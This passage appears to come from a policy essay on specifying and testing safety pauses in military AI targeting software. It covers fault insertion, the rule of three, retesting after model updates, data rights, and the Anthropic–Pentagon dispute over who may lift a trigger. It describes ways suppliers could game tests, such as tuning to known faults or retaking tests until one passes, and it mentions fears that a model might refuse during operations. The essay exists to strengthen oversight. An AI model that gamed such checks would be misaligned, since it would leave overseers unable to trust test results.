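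Nobody has published results suggesting that an image detector could meet this requirement, and the one in Rainey and colleagues' radar tests fell well short of it. If a buyer insisted on 80% now, careful suppliers might not bid, and careless ones would promise it anyway. It would be better to make the checks on dates, distances and versions a condition of acceptance, and to run the image detector in the background until tests show what it can do.

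### Ranking software by its control over a hazard

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, helps a programme decide how thoroughly to examine each piece of software. Engineers can often estimate how likely a metal part is to fail from the history of similar parts, but new software has no such history. The standard therefore bases the decision on both how severe the possible harm is and how much control the software has over the hazard. Its most severe category, "catastrophic", includes any accident that could kill someone, so it covers a mistaken strike.

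| Control category | Example in targeting | Work required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can step in in time | A weapon that picks a target and fires within seconds | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | A weapon that a separate monitor can stop | The same |
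| Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the action, and there are several independent safeguards | Nomination software with separate checks on its data and targets | The same, without the code analysis |
| Influential: the software supplies information for a person's decision | A map that displays known sites | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
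| No safety impact | A program that formats reports | No safety-specific work |

A decision-support system's ranking should reflect how much the commander can check in practice. If a targeter clicks "accept" without knowing why the machine flagged the target, the software has far more control over the outcome than the "influential" category implies. A supplier could argue for that category because a commander makes the decision, and so avoid the analysis of design and code.

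The pause needs its own ranking. If a programme counts it as one of the independent safeguards that justify less work on the nomination model, the pause has to be dependable enough to make up for that missing work. It is also easier to examine than the model, because engineers can read the code that compares a date with a limit and locks a button, whereas they can't read a neural network's millions of numbers the same way.

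### Inserted faults and unfamiliar data

Testers can't wait for errors to turn up. On the hypothetical day, the software made 20 wrong nominations, so collecting 100 would take five days at that rate. Finding them would mean reviewing all 5,000 nominations from those five days in depth, which would take 2,500 staff-hours at half an hour each.

Testers can insert faults by taking a recorded target nomination that was sound and changing one thing, such as the date of a record or the location of a school. They can also cut a data link, stop the detector or install a model version that nobody has approved. Then they check that the software halted in time, froze everything that depended on the nomination and called the right person. The supplier shouldn't know the faults in advance, because it could build software that recognised little else.

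Faults inserted for a test can be easier to catch than real ones. To simulate an outdated record, a tester will probably enter an old date, but the clerk in the earlier example gave old records a new date. Testers should therefore also recreate past failures, including the conditions at Minab.

Tests for unfamiliar images need data that the supplier has never seen. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Pentagon testing manual already requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Testers could hold back a region, a season, a sensor and several types of vehicle. They should report each result separately, since a good average can hide a type of object that the detector almost always misses. Awais and colleagues' results, for example, varied widely between ship types.

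### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the software passes every one of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

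Under the rule of three, testers who run 300 clean trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. They would need 3,000 clean trials to support "below 0.1%". A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so they would then need about 475 trials to support "below 1%".

The trials must be independent. If testers change 300 dates in the same database, they have mostly tested one path through the program 300 times. They need to vary the sensor, the terrain, the workload and the kind of record. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so 300 successful trials in the desert are poor evidence that the pause will work in a city in winter.

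Letting a supplier repeat the test can also undermine the result. Software with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the supplier could take the test ten times without fixing anything and report only the best attempt, that chance would rise to about 40%. The contract should require every attempt to count toward the result.

### Exercises with operators

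The software can pass all of these tests and still fail in use if reviewers clear its pauses without looking. Testers need to watch real targeting staff work whole shifts, with wrong nominations planted among the sound ones. A short demonstration would miss the kind of decline over a working day that Obaro and colleagues found among radiologists.

The most useful exercise would plant errors and compare how many reach final approval on shifts with the pause on and shifts with it off. The count should include errors the detector didn't flag, because staff may check less carefully for those when the pause is on. Someone should also play an impatient commander, to see how often staff ask for an override.

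The rule of three needs particular care here because ten analysts who each review 30 planted errors produce 300 trials, but the sample is still only ten people. If one analyst accepts everything, that could be a fluke or could represent a tenth of the workforce.

### Retesting after each update

A model update can invalidate a trigger even if the detector's code stays the same. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the features the network computes, and a new network computes different ones. A score of 10 might be rare with the old model and ordinary with the new one. Engineers have to score the calibration cases again and reset the trigger before repeating the tests.

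Each update to a large language model is a new model. Anthropic trains a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Clean trials of an earlier version are therefore weak evidence about the new one. Testers should repeat the tests for old faults to make sure they haven't returned, and add new tests that the supplier hasn't had a chance to study.

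### Buying at speed

Current US policy leaves little time to write the pause into contracts and test it. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, quoted by Courtney, a naval engineering officer, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth told the department to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable "within 30 days of public release". He made this a primary criterion for choosing what to buy, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

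The memorandum created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that this power extends to testing, contracting and hiring. The board could presumably waive a Pentagon rule requiring programmes to test their pauses, unless Congress put that rule into law.

The memorandum orders programme managers to insist on modular interfaces, documented well enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. A buyer could use those interfaces to attach a monitor from a different supplier, and that monitor would be less likely to share the nomination model's faults.

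Speed matters more because the Pentagon is short of testers. Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The unit responsible for AI assurance has lost staff too. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but as of August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

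The number of companies allowed to supply frontier models to the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May 2026. If each company released four models a year, testers would have 32 to examine each year.

Maven's latest public accuracy figures show why independent tests matter. In 2024 it identified 60% of objects correctly, while human analysts managed 84%. These figures measure object identification, not the share of nominations that were wrong, and the software may have improved since then. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to check whether it has. They and Courtney also find that the 30-day target conflicts with the approval process. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but Courtney accepts the goal of faster adoption. He writes that certifying software for a military network routinely takes three to six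 months, and Kane and Chaudhry say it can take 12 to 18.

### What the software pathway leaves out

Ordinary Pentagon rules would leave much of the specimen requirement to the programme office. The Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, has a planning phase in which a programme writes its strategies for testing, security and support. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) worked through that phase for an imaginary targeting system that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person. They did the same for a conventional flight-planning program as a comparison.

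They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | What the guidance lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific detail in the core instruction, which a programme must find in separate documents |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
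| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | Clear triggers for detecting drift, retraining and renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A review that checks whether people can override the system |

The existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI. Of these gaps, the missing triggers matter most for pauses. Lugo and Davis warn that without them, a programme may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs. They recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with plans that state what should prompt retraining, a return to the old version or a new approval.

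The study examines documents rather than real programmes. One author assigned all the ratings, and another expert might have distinguished "explicit" from "partial" differently. A capable programme office can also fill these gaps itself if it knows what to ask for.

### Data rights

A military that owns a copy of the software may still be unable to test its pause. To calibrate a detector, testers need the model's features or anomaly scores, not just its final labels. To investigate an error the detector missed, they need the logs and the exact model version. The contract should give the government all of these, along with the right to show them to an outside laboratory and to keep running an earlier version of the model.

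These rights are hard to obtain later, when the supplier knows that the military depends on its product. Lugo and Davis note that programmes are already supposed to plan for them early under Pentagon policy. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department often can't use data from its own operations to train AI because it didn't secure the rights in its contracts.

### Who may change or lift a trigger

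A supplier that controls the pause could stop a military operation, and a commander who controls it could switch the pause off when it becomes inconvenient. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how the Pentagon reacts to limits set by a supplier, though it was about limits on use rather than pauses.

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful uses". When Anthropic refused to drop those two limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

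The limits were written down, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it. The government version of Claude had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene.

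The Pentagon's main worry was that a company might interfere with a war. Emil Michael, a senior official, stated that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. Still, Michael's objection would be strong against any pause that only a supplier could lift, because the supplier's staff would have no targeting information and a commander under attack might have only seconds to wait.

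Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during operations, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

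*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), which criticises the ruling, reports that the majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to train the model and, in theory, to send updates. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

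After the appeals court's ruling, a supplier has good reason not to build in a pause that the government didn't request, because stopping during an operation could look like a refusal to cooperate. A presidential memorandum from June also orders the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. If the government specifies the pause and sets the triggers, the supplier is following an instruction rather than imposing a restriction of its own.

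Government control creates the opposite danger, since the people who want an attack to go ahead may also be able to loosen the trigger. Kane and Chaudhry think it is a mistake to leave such policy to companies, but they add that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge. The contract could divide the authority:

- A commander may make a trigger more sensitive at any time, but may loosen it only through an emergency override that expires.
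- A test authority outside the commander's chain of command approves any lasting change, after repeating the relevant tests.
- The supplier may propose changes and must report faults it discovers, but cannot change, trip or lift a trigger.

### The programme manager's objections

A programme manager could reasonably object to the cost. The specimen's image test needs 100 wrong nominations for each type of terrain, so ten types would need 1,000. An exercise that took 20 analysts two weeks would use 1,600 staff-hours. Programmes could share much of this expense by using the same secret test data, but Courtney reports that no service has to accept another's test evidence. The checks on dates and distances are cheap enough to justify even without sharing.

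Delay is a more serious objection, because an opponent may be updating its software too. But the old version can usually keep working while testers examine the new one, so a month's delay only postpones the new version's improvements. Computers can run most of the fault tests overnight, and if the test data and reviewers are ready beforehand, testing an ordinary update might take no more than 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry suggest also saving time on security approval, by granting it provisionally to fast-changing models while still testing separately whether they work. An urgent repair could go into service sooner if it were limited to a few types of target and each nomination received a full review.

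The manager may also worry that the contract will be too rigid, since a trigger that suits a desert campaign could cause hundreds of false alarms in a city, and renegotiating can take months. The trigger levels and age limits should therefore sit in a table that the government can change without the supplier's consent, while the contract fixes how the software must respond to them. Because this also makes the limits easier to loosen, every change needs the name of the person responsible, a reason and an expiry date.

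Pass-or-fail targets have a drawback even when the numbers are flexible. A supplier that meets the 80% target has kept its promise even if one of the cases in the other 20% leads to a strike on a school. Commanders need to know the miss rate before they use the software, because a certificate marked only "passed" could persuade them that the pause will catch everything.
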